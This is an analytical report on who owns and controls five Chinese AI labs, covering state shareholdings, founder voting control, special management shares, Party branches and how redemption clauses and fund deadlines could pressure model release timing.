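Moonshot added several state investors about eleven weeks before WireScreen's tracing. In *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, Cheng (2026) names the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under the state-owned Shanghai Guosheng Group, and China Mobile. Meituan's venture arm led the funding round. On May 19, Yicai Global (2026) relayed a report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe that several state-owned enterprises had appeared on Moonshot's "latest shareholder list".

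That is hard to reconcile with an August shareholder register in which WireScreen found no government body and no entity that looked state-owned. China Mobile, for example, is neither an individual nor a partnership, so it does not seem to hold shares directly under its own name.

The May investors may have bought in through partnerships. If so, WireScreen's totals could already include their stakes, with China Mobile's under the central SASAC or the state enterprises and the Guosheng fund's under Shanghai's SASAC. No Beijing body is among the five largest government holders, though one could be among the thirteen small ones. Alternatively, the registry may not yet have recorded the May round when WireScreen checked it.

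The investors may also have bought shares in Moonshot's offshore holding company, which does not file in China. Moonshot emailed its shareholders that same week that it would start dismantling its offshore structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). So ownership was about to move between companies just as the new money arrived.

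The public evidence does not settle which of these happened, so it is not yet clear whether the May investors are already part of the 18.1 percent or should be added to it.

Later funding rounds add to the uncertainty. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that Moonshot closed a $3.5 billion round in July at a valuation of $35 billion and began looking for more money at $50 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). If the $35 billion includes the new cash, the July investors received a tenth of the company and everyone else's percentage fell by a tenth. The same dilution would reduce the 18.1 percent figure for the Beijing company to 16.3 percent, provided that the register predates the round and no state investor took part. State participation would raise the figure.

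A prospectus would clarify much of this, but Moonshot filed its Hong Kong application confidentially. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company was also considering a Shanghai listing, which would require a second prospectus. Readers of that prospectus would still have to trace the funds themselves, because China's rules on state shareholdings in listed companies do not class a limited partnership as a state shareholder, even when the state supplied its money.

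### The state's share of each lab

Figures are available for only three of the five labs. The table uses WireScreen's numbers and adds later news where it changes how to interpret them.

| Lab | State share found | Company measured | Date | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% (a national AI fund) | Hangzhou operating company | August 6, 2026 | Predates the autumn round, which brought in China Mobile and China Telecom |
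| Moonshot | 18.1% (eighteen government bodies) | Beijing operating company | August 6, 2026 | Leaves out the offshore company and most state enterprises; unclear whether it covers the May and July rounds |
| StepFun | No figure | Shanghai operating company | Register from before April 2026 | State investors joined in January; rebuilt register not yet available in August |
| MiniMax | No figure | Whole listed group | August 6, 2026 | No government total published, which does not mean zero |
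| Zhipu | 4.9% (government bodies), plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University | Listed company | Prospectus, December 2025 | Misses any trading or new shares since the listing |

Ranking the labs by this table would be a mistake because DeepSeek's figure is already out of date and Moonshot's covers only part of a group whose other shareholders are mostly unknown.

WireScreen is inconsistent about the source of Zhipu's 4.9 percent. In one place it says the figure is printed in the prospectus, and in another that it calculated every percentage itself except the founders' joint 30.2 percent. It is worth checking the prospectus before quoting the number. If the number is there, it should be the most reliable of the figures, because anyone can look it up. Whether to add Tsinghua's 3.5 percent depends on the question. Tsinghua is a public university, but Zhipu started there, so it is hardly the same kind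 of investor as a finance bureau.

Hong Kong's disclosure rules are of limited help in tracing state money in MiniMax. They require an investor to report a stake once it reaches 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares, so a city fund with 4 percent could stay out of the reports. Several such funds could together own much more than Zhipu's government holders do.

The missing number matters most for StepFun. Besides the Shanghai city investment vehicles, the state-owned insurer China Life and Pudong Venture Capital joined its January 2026 round. In May it raised almost $2.5 billion more from phone and chip companies and the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). The Hong Kong government owns that corporation, so its money is public but comes from outside mainland China. An analyst could classify it as state capital, foreign capital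 or both, depending on the definitions, so it is safest to list it separately.

StepFun's new register may not fill the gap. In April the company became a joint-stock company, the form it needs for a listing. Under Chinese company law, the registry has to record all shareholders of an ordinary limited company but only the founding shareholders of a joint-stock company. January's investors should therefore appear on the new register, but those who first bought in May might not.

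StepFun's prospectus will also take longer than planned. According to 鉅亨網's *#階躍星辰 新聞* (2026), a Taiwanese news page, Reuters reported on December 4 that the company had suspended its Hong Kong listing while regulators examined technology investments supported by Chen Jining, Shanghai's ousted Party secretary.

### Misreading the result

The easiest mistake is to confuse the mainland company with the whole group. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, for example, anywhere from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and Moonshot has never confirmed a figure. Yang and the two largest funds own 67.6 percent of the Beijing company, which leaves 32.4 percent for everyone else. If the 36 percent report is right, at least some of Alibaba's shares must therefore be in the offshore company. If the offshore investors exchanged their shares for half of a merged company, the government bodies' 18.1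 percent stake in the Beijing company would become about 9 percent of the merged company.

Registered owners are not always the real ones. WireScreen's records for DeepSeek attribute 1.7 percent to Pony Ma and 1 percent to Xu Chenye, two of Tencent's founders, and WireScreen interprets this as a personal interest in the lab. That may well be right, but Tencent has long used variable interest entities, which individuals can own on paper, so the two might instead hold the shares for Tencent. A government body could also have someone else hold shares for it, and multiplying stakes through the chain of shareholders would not reveal that.

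StepFun's old register shows that an outdated record can mislead. WireScreen lists 99 percent for StepFun in its holding and control column, although Tencent and several state investors had already backed the company. Either those investors held their shares offshore or the register had not been updated. 凤凰网科技 reports that StepFun's registered capital, the face value of its shares, then rose by 135 percent. If all the new shares went to others, a 99 percent stake would have fallen to about 42 percent. If existing shareholders received them in proportion to their holdings, the stake would not have changed. The increase suggests that the old register needs replacing, but it does not show who now owns what.

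Even an accurate total can mix investors who have little in common. Without the pension fund, the government bodies' share of Moonshot falls from 18.1 to 10.7 percent, and the largest remaining government holder is Shenzhen's finance bureau, with 2.7 percent. Shenzhen might have acquired that stake without any official choosing Moonshot. According to KrASIA, the city's fund of funds for early-stage companies has backed more than 80 smaller funds, which together have invested in nearly 1,000 start-ups. WireScreen does not say whether Shenzhen's money reached Moonshot through that fund.

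By contrast, Beijing's Haidian district launched a 10 billion yuan fund in February 2025 and has committed 9.9 billion of it through a single state-owned company. If that fund bought 2.7 percent of a lab, tracing the money would give almost the same number for Haidian as for Shenzhen. But Haidian would have set up the fund and supplied nearly all its money, and its officials would probably know the lab's founder.

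A shareholder with a small stake can still have influence. The 0.28 percent stake in DeepSeek was the only outside stake with a vote after the June round. A shareholder can also matter because of what else it supplies. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that working with China Mobile could give Moonshot steadier access to computing power and hundreds of millions of potential users. If that happened, Moonshot would have good reason to listen to China Mobile, even if China Mobile owned few of its shares.

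## Finding out who holds votes, vetoes and Party authority

A share normally carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but a charter or contract can separate the two. DeepSeek's commercial investors have invested tens of billions of yuan but have no vote. A state investor owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and has a seat on its board. Tracing ownership therefore shows who gains if a lab does well, but finding out who could delay a model or change a safety policy requires a separate search of charters, registers and contract terms.

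### How ownership and control come apart

Some companies issue two classes of share, one with ten votes and the other with one. A founder who owns 20 percent of such a company by holding all the ten-vote shares has 71 percent of the votes (200 of every 280).

Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve large plans. A lone director on a board of seven can be outvoted but still reads the board papers, and so might hear about a failed safety test months before the public. A veto is stronger, because its holder can block certain decisions however the others vote. Venture investors usually ask for vetoes over new shares, mergers and a sale of the company. A veto over model releases would matter far more for safety, but none is publicly known at the five labs.

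Information rights entitle an investor to see accounts or other records. Lock-ups bar an investor from selling for a fixed period, which removes the threat to sell but also reduces the pressure for a quick exit.

Under China's Company Law, most shareholder decisions need a majority of the votes, but changing the company's articles or capital, merging it or closing it down needs two-thirds. A shareholder list can therefore help show who can pass most decisions alone and who, with more than a third of the votes, can block the decisions that need two-thirds.

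### DeepSeek's first outside money

Before 2026, one partnership, Ningbo Chengen, was the registered owner of almost all of DeepSeek. Exovera's *DEEPSEEK (深度求索)* (2025) lists it as the investor from August 2023. Liang Wenfeng personally held 1 percent. Shortly before the first funding round, the company raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan and Liang's direct holding rose to 34 percent, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc*. DigiTimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* calls this a veto stake because it was just over a third.

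DeepSeek's funding round in June 2026 raised more than 50 billion yuan. *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (金融界, 2026) relays the terms from The Information, an American technology news site, which got them from unnamed people. Investors received a share of the economic gains but no votes. They could not sell for five years and did not expect board seats. The one exception was the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, received votes and was exempt from the lock-up.

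DeepSeek has not published the terms, but the company register confirms the structure. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports two new direct shareholders in July: the national fund, with about 0.28 percent, and a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, with 8.52 percent. Tencent supplied about a third of the partnership's money. The battery maker CATL, the games company NetEase and the online retailer JD.com were also partners.

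A partnership's general partner votes the shares that the partnership owns. Hangzhou Chengli's general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a small company of which Liang owns 99 percent, as 刘 reports in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). Liang therefore votes the shares bought with Tencent's 10 billion yuan.

The national fund's percentage can be checked from an unlikely source, a luggage maker called Anhui Korrun. One of its subsidiaries had invested in a fund that paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek, and Korrun had to tell the stock exchange. Baptista (2026), for Reuters, worked out the implied value of the whole company:

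2.90 billion ÷ 0.008265 = 350.88 billion yuan

One billion yuan is 0.285 percent of that. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the fund's payment more exactly as about 980 million yuan, or 0.279 percent. Both percentages round to the registered 0.28. A source quoted in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, which would make the stake 0.25 percent, further from the registered figure.

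It is less clear what Liang's own money bought. Jiang reports that Liang supplied around 20 billion yuan, the largest amount in the round, although earlier speculation was that the state's semiconductor fund would lead it. But the partnership and the national fund acquired 8.8 percent of DeepSeek, which accounts for all the new capital registered in July. At Korrun's price, that stake cost about 31 billion yuan, the size of the round without Liang's money. Perhaps Liang's 20 billion paid for the earlier increase in registered capital to 15 million yuan. If so, Liang paid a far lower price than the outside investors did, on terms nobody has published.

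### What 0.28 percent can do

The fund's 0.28 percent stake is too small to pass or block a resolution at a shareholders' meeting, and far below the 10 percent of votes the fund would need to call a special meeting.

Being a direct shareholder still has some value. Under the Company Law, any shareholder in a limited company like DeepSeek can read and copy the articles of association, the minutes of shareholders' meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports. It can also ask to inspect the account books and ask a court to cancel a resolution that violates the articles. Tencent invested ten times as much but has no such rights against DeepSeek, because its legal relationship is with Hangzhou Chengli. Catenaa, a weak source, says the non-voting investors did get access to financial data.

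None of these rights clearly extends to safety. If the board passed a resolution approving a launch, the fund could learn of the approval, but it would have no legal claim to the test results the board relied on.

These rights will also shrink if DeepSeek becomes a joint-stock company to list. A shareholder would then need to hold 3 percent of the shares for 180 days to inspect the books, and 1 percent to put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting.

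A side agreement could give the fund much more, such as a veto or a right to be consulted, and the register would not show it. Nobody has reported such an agreement. DeepSeek would listen to the fund's sponsors, two central ministries, even if they held no shares, so the vote probably adds little to what the state could already do. The exemption from the lock-up may have been worth more to the fund than the vote, since the fund can sell whenever it finds a buyer.

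### The second round

刘 reports that DeepSeek began raising money again in mid-July, with a target of 50 billion yuan. Demand pushed the total to about 105.5 billion by October. The 31 new investors joined a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. Both partnerships have the same general partner, and 郑 confirms that investors in the second have no votes either. Reports of the second round do not mention a lock-up.

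State-linked investors supplied about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in June, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, lists each partner's share from the partnership's register, which allows a rough check. China Mobile and Citic Securities supplied 7.65 percent each, an entity linked to the insurer China Life 4.78, and China Telecom 2.87. Two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC supplied 1.91 percent between them, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.60. These shares add up to about 26.5 percent.

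Those shares add up to 26.5 percent of the partnership. Adding the 1 billion yuan that the national AI fund reportedly invested brings the total to 27 percent of the round. The reported figure therefore seems to treat all these investors as wholly state-owned, though several are listed companies with private shareholders. It also leaves out state money inside private funds. For example, 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) notes that several state-owned banks had acquired small indirect stakes in the first round through the National Green Development Fund.

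The national fund does not appear among the 31 partners, so it probably invested directly again. The change in registered capital supports this. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports that registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, and 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reports that Hangzhou Chengyan subscribed 3,438,974 yuan of that. No other new shareholder joined the register, so an existing one must have taken the remaining 32,237 yuan. At the second round's valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that remainder was worth about 1 billion yuan, which matches what the fund is said to have paid. If it went to the fund, the fund now holds 0.39 percent.

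The table shows the resulting ownership of DeepSeek's operating company. The percentages are calculated from registered capital, assuming the older shareholders have not sold any of their stakes.

| Registered shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Who directs the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Chengen, the original partnership | 49.7% | Almost certainly Liang |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 25.6% | Liang |
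| Hangzhou Chengyan, second-round investors | 17.3% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengli, first-round investors | 7.0% | Liang, through Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.4% | The fund |

Liang's direct holding has fallen below a third, so it no longer carries a veto by itself, but this hardly matters if Liang also controls Ningbo Chengen. IT之家 puts Liang's direct and indirect ownership of DeepSeek at 67.42 percent, which implies that Liang owns about 84 percent of Ningbo Chengen. Liang therefore probably controls more than 99 percent of DeepSeek's votes. The identifiable state-linked investors own about 5 percent of the company and hold 0.4 percent of the votes.

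The investors seem to have had little choice about this. People close to the deal told 杨 that some had asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek gave participants little information about itself, vetted the limited partners behind the funds and turned down at least one. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure, which shows that a state body cared about control but could not get the terms it needed.

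A founder with this much power can ignore investors, whether they want a faster launch or more testing. According to Jiang's source, Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek was interested only in work that made its models more intelligent. Fortune (2026) reports a pledge, at one or more such meetings, to keep developing open-source models. A shareholder who thought the next set of weights was too dangerous to publish could not outvote Liang and would have to rely on persuasion.

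刘 reports market talk that DeepSeek will file a prospectus by the end of 2026 to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, the exchange's board for technology companies. The prospectus should reveal any special rights the national fund holds. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities, one of the largest state-linked investors, as the bank to prepare the listing, which gives Citic a working relationship with management that the other limited partners lack.

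### Founder control at the other labs

MiniMax has share classes with unequal voting power, shown by the "W" in its Hong Kong stock name, which stands for weighted voting rights. Hong Kong limits the shares with extra votes to ten votes each and allows only directors to hold them. These shares carry one vote each on a few matters, including changes to the company's articles and the choice of independent directors. The founders can therefore win ordinary votes with a minority of the shares, and a state fund that buys MiniMax stock on the exchange gets the shares with less voting power.

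Zhipu has one vote per share, so its founders are easier to outvote. Together they hold 30.2 percent of the votes. Changing the articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so the founders can block a change if fewer than about 90 percent of all shares are voted. They cannot pass anything alone. The government bodies' 4.9 percent and Tsinghua's 3.5 percent could decide a close vote, although nothing public suggests that these holders act together.

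Yang Zhilin holds 51.8 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company, which is enough to pass ordinary decisions but not to change its articles of association. Eighteen government bodies together hold 18.1 percent, which is not enough to block such a change without other shareholders' support. They hold this stake through funds and partnerships, whose managers normally cast the votes instead of the bodies themselves. All this could change when Moonshot merges its offshore and mainland ownership.

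### Special management shares

The state can also take a small stake that gives it more power than a stake of that size normally would. Official documents call this a special management share, and the press calls it a golden share. The Party leadership proposed these shares in 2013 for state-owned media groups that were becoming commercial companies, and internet regulators later extended them to private platforms that carry news and video.

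The clearest public description comes from Weibo, a social network that has to explain its ownership to American investors because it is listed in New York. In 2020 a state-backed company paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1 percent of Weibo's main operating subsidiary in China. According to Weibo's annual reports, the investor can appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

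In April 2021 WangTouZhongWen bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, the ByteDance subsidiary that held important licences for its Chinese apps. In August, Reuters reported that the buyer had three state owners: a fund set up by the finance ministry and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China; a company under the state broadcaster; and the Beijing city government's investment arm. The buyer appointed Wu Shugang, an official with a background in propaganda work, to one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that the subsidiary's charter gave Wu a say in business strategy and investment plans, and control over content on its Chinese media platforms.

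In the same report, the Financial Times wrote that an entity linked to the Cyberspace Administration's fund had just bought a 1 percent stake in Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba media subsidiary, and that a new director had joined its board. People familiar with the purchase said officials wanted tighter control over content on Alibaba's video site, Youku, and its web browser.

Much less is known about how these directors use their powers. Public accounts describe the rights and, in Alibaba's case, their purpose, but they don't report a vote in which a state director stopped a product. The rights may work mainly by leading managers to check with the director first, which would leave no public trace. ByteDance says the stake concerns its Chinese licences and does not affect TikTok outside China.

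All the known cases of special management shares involve content, so such a share at an AI lab would be good evidence that officials care about content security, but weak evidence that they care whether a model helps people make pathogens. A director with a say in strategy could still ask about pathogens. A 1 percent stake in the subsidiary that runs a news app also gives no automatic power over a different subsidiary that trains the group's models.

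None of the five independent labs is known to have a special management share. The evidence is strongest for Moonshot, whose Beijing company had no government body as a direct shareholder in August 2026. Like a special management share, the national fund's investment in DeepSeek gives a state investor a tiny voting stake. But the fund paid the full market price, it serves industrial policy rather than media regulation, and nobody has reported that it has a board seat or a veto. For the other three labs, the only evidence is the absence of reports. MiniMax most needs checking, because it runs consumer apps and the stake could be in one of its mainland subsidiaries.

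### Party organisations

A company can have a Party organisation even if the Party holds no shares in it. The Communist Party's constitution requires a primary organisation wherever three or more full members work, including in private companies. Article 18 of the Company Law requires companies to provide "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, such as a room and time to meet.

A Party organisation's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party constitution gives the Party committee a leading role and authority to discuss and decide major issues. Article 170 of the Company Law repeats this for state-funded companies. Senior managers often sit on the committee. In a private company, the Party organisation is supposed to carry out Party policy, guide the firm to obey the law, lead the trade union and the Youth League, and look after the interests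 of everyone involved. Neither the Party constitution nor the Company Law gives it a vote on the board or a veto over management.

A minority state investment does not turn a private lab into a state-owned enterprise in this sense. China Mobile's Party committee can discuss whether China Mobile should invest in DeepSeek, but this gives it no authority over what DeepSeek releases.

Much of a Party branch's work is routine, such as recruiting members, collecting dues, holding study sessions on leaders' speeches and organising volunteering. Branches also deal with the district officials who supervise them, and companies often want to know these officials anyway.

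Among companies that train large models, ByteDance has the best-documented Party organisation. Its Party secretary in the late 2010s, Zhang Fuping, was also a vice-president of the company. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke-sharing app, and its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen Party-building, work more closely with official media and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Regulators applied this pressure three years before the state bought its 1 percent stake.

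There is much less evidence about the five independents. They recruit heavily from Tsinghua and other elite universities, where many students join the Party, so each almost certainly employs at least three members and should have a branch. This inference from the rule doesn't show who the secretary is or whether management listens.

### What studies of private firms have found

The share of private companies with a Party organisation rose from 27.4 percent in 2002 to 48.3 percent in 2018, according to Neil Thomas's analysis of a long-running national survey in *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020). The Party's own count was 73.1 percent of non-state firms in 2017. The gap may come from small firms that share a joint branch, or from officials who overreported to meet targets.

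Starting in 2015, the Party told state-owned companies to give it a formal role in their charters. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt tracked the charters of listed companies up to 2018. About nine in ten state-owned companies had made the change. Private companies were under no instruction to do so, and only about 6 percent had, despite strong political encouragement. Charters are easy to check, so this is a good test to apply to a listed lab such as Zhipu.

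Dong, Luo and Wei, in *Social Insurance with Chinese Characteristics* (2016), found in national survey data that private firms with a Party organisation provided more social insurance for their employees. Li, Meng, Wang and Zhou, in *Political Connections, Financing and Firm Performance* (2008), found that private entrepreneurs who belonged to the Party ran better-performing firms and could borrow more easily from state banks. Membership helped most where courts and markets were weak.

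These studies compare firms that made different choices about Party branches, which limits what they can prove. A larger and better-run company is more likely both to have a Party branch and to insure its staff. The researchers controlled for such differences as far as their surveys allowed, but survey data may not capture a founder's caution, which could lead to both. The firms were mostly ordinary manufacturers and traders, and none of the studies measured product safety or the testing of AI models.

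Some observers see Party organisations as a channel for political instructions. The rules support this view, since even a private firm's branch must carry out Party policy, and its secretary answers to a higher Party body as well as to the employer. Such a channel could be important in a crisis even if it is invisible the rest of the time. Others see the organisations as liaison and personnel offices that help companies get along with local government. The insurance and borrowing results fit that view better, as does the small number of private firms that gave the Party a role in their charters.

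The liaison view is the better default for the five labs, because there is no documented case of a Party branch changing a release or a test at any of them. It could be wrong for a particular lab, and the branch secretary's other duties would help show whether it is. A secretary who works in human resources probably organises meetings, while one who also heads content review or sits on the executive team can act on an instruction quickly. The existence of a branch is weak evidence of Party influence, since nearly every sizeable lab ought to have one.

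### A checklist for grading control

A claim about control is documented if anyone can check it in a register, charter, prospectus or company statement. It is reported if it rests on journalists' unnamed sources, even if many outlets repeat it. It is inferred if it follows from a calculation or a general rule. The state's 0.28 percent stake in DeepSeek is documented, the fund's voting rights are reported, and the stake's rise to 0.39 percent is inferred.

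1. **Which company trains and releases the models?** Rights in a sister company may not reach it. Look for the name on the model licence and in the app's terms of service.
2. **Who votes each block of shares?** For a partnership, find the general partner and then its owner. The limited partners' names show only where the money came from.
3. **Can anyone pass or block a decision alone?** Compare each bloc with a half, a third and two-thirds, and look for shares with extra votes.
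4. **Who appoints the directors?** The register names them but often not who chose them. Treat a link to an investor as an inference unless a charter or prospectus confirms it.
5. **What do the vetoes cover?** A veto over new shares is ordinary investor protection. One over content or model releases would be a real finding. A press story that mentions "special rights" without naming them counts as reported at best.
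6. **What can each investor see, and when can it sell?** Look for rights to safety information as well as accounts, and for the date on which any lock-up ends.
7. **Does the Party organisation have a formal role?** Search the charter for it, then find the secretary's other job. If neither turns up, the existence of a branch is an inference from the three-member rule.
8. **Has anyone used the power?** Look for a blocked decision, a replaced manager or a delayed launch. Record a right that nobody is known to have used as a right, and leave its influence on the lab as an open question.

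## Reading what state investors reward and punish

An investor with no vote can still pressure a lab by setting a date for getting its money back, or by making local spending a condition of the investment. State funds often do both. Their managers also have to satisfy the officials who grade them, and some of the scorecards are public.

### How twenty years becomes five

Government guidance funds nominally run for 15 to 20 years, but much of that time can pass before the money reaches a company. Suppose a 20-year national fund takes three years to pass money through a regional fund to an eight-year sub-fund, which buys into a lab at the end of its third year. The sub-fund then has to sell its stake within five years, even though the national fund has 14 years left.

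Officials may have even less time. Wang says local officials usually change posts every three to five years, so they prefer investments that will show progress before their next review. An official who approves an investment two years into a posting may have only a year left to show a result. That is usually too short for a research programme to produce results, but it can be long enough for a company to open a new office or reach a higher valuation.

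Return-investment requirements, known as *fantou*, also set deadlines. A 2024 scorecard from Shenzhen's Bao'an district, published by the venture capital news site PEdaily, awards a sub-fund up to 15 points for investing in local companies. The target is the district's contribution multiplied by an agreed number. If the district's 100 million yuan has been paid in for a full year and the multiple is 1.5, the sub-fund has to invest 150 million in Bao'an to earn all 15 points. If it invests 120 million, it gets 12.

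The district checks progress in stages, so the manager cannot leave the local spending until the end. An investment does not count if the company pays no tax or social insurance in Bao'an, or passes the money straight to an affiliate elsewhere. By comparison, investing in the agreed industries earns at most five points.

A lab that takes money on these terms might have to hire engineers in a city it would not otherwise have chosen. Wang reports that companies often give up longer-term work to meet such targets. That work could include safety research that leads to no product, but also any other slow research. Wang does not mention safety, and it is not on the scorecard.

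Private investors in China are often impatient too, because their funds also have short lives.

### Redemption clauses

A redemption clause lets an investor make the company or its founder buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if the company misses a target. The target is usually a stock market listing by a set date, though some contracts use revenue or valuation. If an investor put in 100 million yuan and redeems after five years at 8 percent simple interest, the bill is:

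100 million + (100 million × 8% × 5) = 140 million yuan

These clauses are rare in American venture capital but standard in China. The Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners estimates that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals contain one, according to a Financial Times report excerpted on Slashdot. Wang gives the same figure, which may well come from the same firm. The China chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2025*, by Catherine Chen and Shaun Gao of Zhong Lun Law Firm, puts it at over 90 percent. The deals law firms handle may include these clauses more often than deals in the market as a whole, but it is safe to assume that most deals have them.

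In about two-thirds of these arrangements, the founder is personally liable. Chen and Gao also say that over 90 percent of redemption lawsuits name both the company and the founder. That figure covers only disputes that reached court, so it is not an estimate of the share of all founders who have accepted personal liability.

Investors have reason to pursue founders personally, because a company normally has to reduce its capital before it can buy back shares, and a founder whose company is in trouble has little desire to cooperate. ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals* explains that courts have generally upheld founders' personal promises but are more cautious about claims on the company. A founder who cannot pay may face seizure of assets, travel restrictions and a place on a national credit blacklist. Chen and Gao add that China has no personal bankruptcy law to clear such a debt,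 although Shenzhen has run a local scheme since 2021.

For years many founders treated these clauses as a formality. Wang Ronghui, who ran a childcare chain, told the Financial Times that investors had promised verbally never to enforce the clauses, and that nobody did in 2017 and 2018. Listings then became scarce. The Japan Times (2024) reported that investors were demanding repayment or threatening to sue after start-ups missed their listing dates. Caixin Global's *Why China's Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026) reported that investors were invoking the clauses far more often by February 2026.

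Investors who win in court seldom recover all their money, but the process can still ruin the founder. Caixin Global's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024) reports Lifeng's finding that courts sided with investors in over 82 percent of buyback disputes, but only 4.62 percent ended in full repayment.

The move from foreign to domestic money probably made these terms harsher for founders. Zhen Liu, who heads the China practice at the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, said in an interview that founders had no personal liability for redemption in 99 percent of the offshore deals Liu had handled. That figure covers only one lawyer's work, but it is very far from the two-thirds that Chen and Gao report for China generally. The interview, Gunderson Dettmer's *Head of China Practice, Zhen Liu, Interviewed by Mergermarket* (2025), also notes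 that a few dollar investors have recently begun to ask founders for personal backing.

This difference seems to depend on whether the investor buys shares in a mainland company under customary mainland terms. State funds nearly always do, but state ownership does not explain the difference, because private funds that invest in yuan use the same clauses. It is therefore worth checking which company issued a lab's shares, and in which currency, before blaming harsh terms on the state.

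### How a missed listing date could affect a release

The link between redemption clauses and safety is an inference from how these contracts usually work. No public evidence shows that a redemption clause led any of the five labs to release a model early.

In the example above, each extra month of waiting adds about 0.67 million yuan in interest. But if the company misses its listing date, the full 140 million can fall due at once. A lab that had sold 2 billion yuan of shares on the same terms could owe 2.8 billion. Delaying a model by two months for more tests might cost little three years before the deadline, but it might bankrupt the lab if the deadline is close.

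This matters only if the listing depends on the model, which it might if the lab needs launch revenue in its accounts or a strong new model to interest investors. A founder who is personally liable would then have a reason to release on schedule even if the lab's own testers wanted more time.

China's Supreme People's Court has made it harder for investors to wait. Chen and Gao explain that if the contract sets no period for using the right, it generally lapses six months after the missed target. An investor willing to give a lab another year therefore has to make a claim or get a new agreement signed.

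However, redeeming makes sense only if the shares are worth less than the payout. An investor whose 100 million yuan stake has grown to 500 million would give up 360 million by redeeming it for 140 million. Moonshot's valuation reached $35 billion in July 2026, so its early investors have almost no reason to redeem. Redemption pressure should be strongest at struggling labs, and from investors who bought most recently at the highest prices.

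StepFun is the lab to watch. Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, that StepFun had suspended its listing while regulators examined technology investments that Shanghai's ousted Party secretary had supported. Hong Kong's exchange normally makes investors suspend redemption rights when a company applies to list, but lets those rights revive if the listing falls through. If StepFun's contracts contain redemption clauses with a date attached, a long suspension could trigger them. Its investors have not published those contracts, and they might well prefer to wait rather than redeem.

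DeepSeek is at the other extreme. Its first-round investors agreed not to sell for five years, and the reported terms include no redemption clause.

### Fear of losing state assets

A private fund manager who loses 100 million yuan has to answer to limited partners. A state manager may also have to answer to auditors or the Party's discipline inspectors, sometimes long after changing jobs. State Council rules from 2016 hold managers of state enterprises accountable for life for major investment decisions that violate regulations and cause serious losses.

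This fear makes many state funds cautious. Lianhe Credit Rating's *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026) lists low risk tolerance among the funds' main faults and says that some prefer companies close to listing, while start-ups at the laboratory stage go unfunded.

Cautious investors may not make labs more cautious, because an investor who fears blame for a loss may insist on a deadline that a bolder one would waive. A state manager who lets a redemption right lapse has given up a claim on behalf of the state. If the manager sues instead, he or she can show that the fund did what it could, even if it recovers nothing.

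Caixin Global reports that Shenzhen Capital Group, a large venture investor backed by the city government, has invited bids from lawyers for numerous cases, most of them about buybacks. This is consistent with fear of blame but doesn't prove it. The group's huge portfolio could explain the number of cases. Private investors also sue, but they seldom have to advertise for lawyers, so their cases may be less visible.

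Fear of blame could also slow the release of a model that might cause a scandal. Officials most obviously fear political scandals, so this caution probably improves content security more than frontier safety.

### What the new fund rules changed

In its January 2025 guidance, the State Council told evaluators to tolerate normal losses. The guidance also covered local reinvestment and how governments should grade their funds. Its wording is firmer on some points than on others.

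| Subject | What funds or officials must do | What the guidance only encourages or permits |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Stop judging a fund simply by one project or one year | Exempt managers from blame if they did proper checks and followed the rules |
| Local reinvestment | Stop setting up funds in order to attract companies to an area | Reduce or drop *fantou* ratios |
| Assessment | Grade funds mainly on whether they achieve policy goals | Give venture funds longer lives and longer evaluation cycles |

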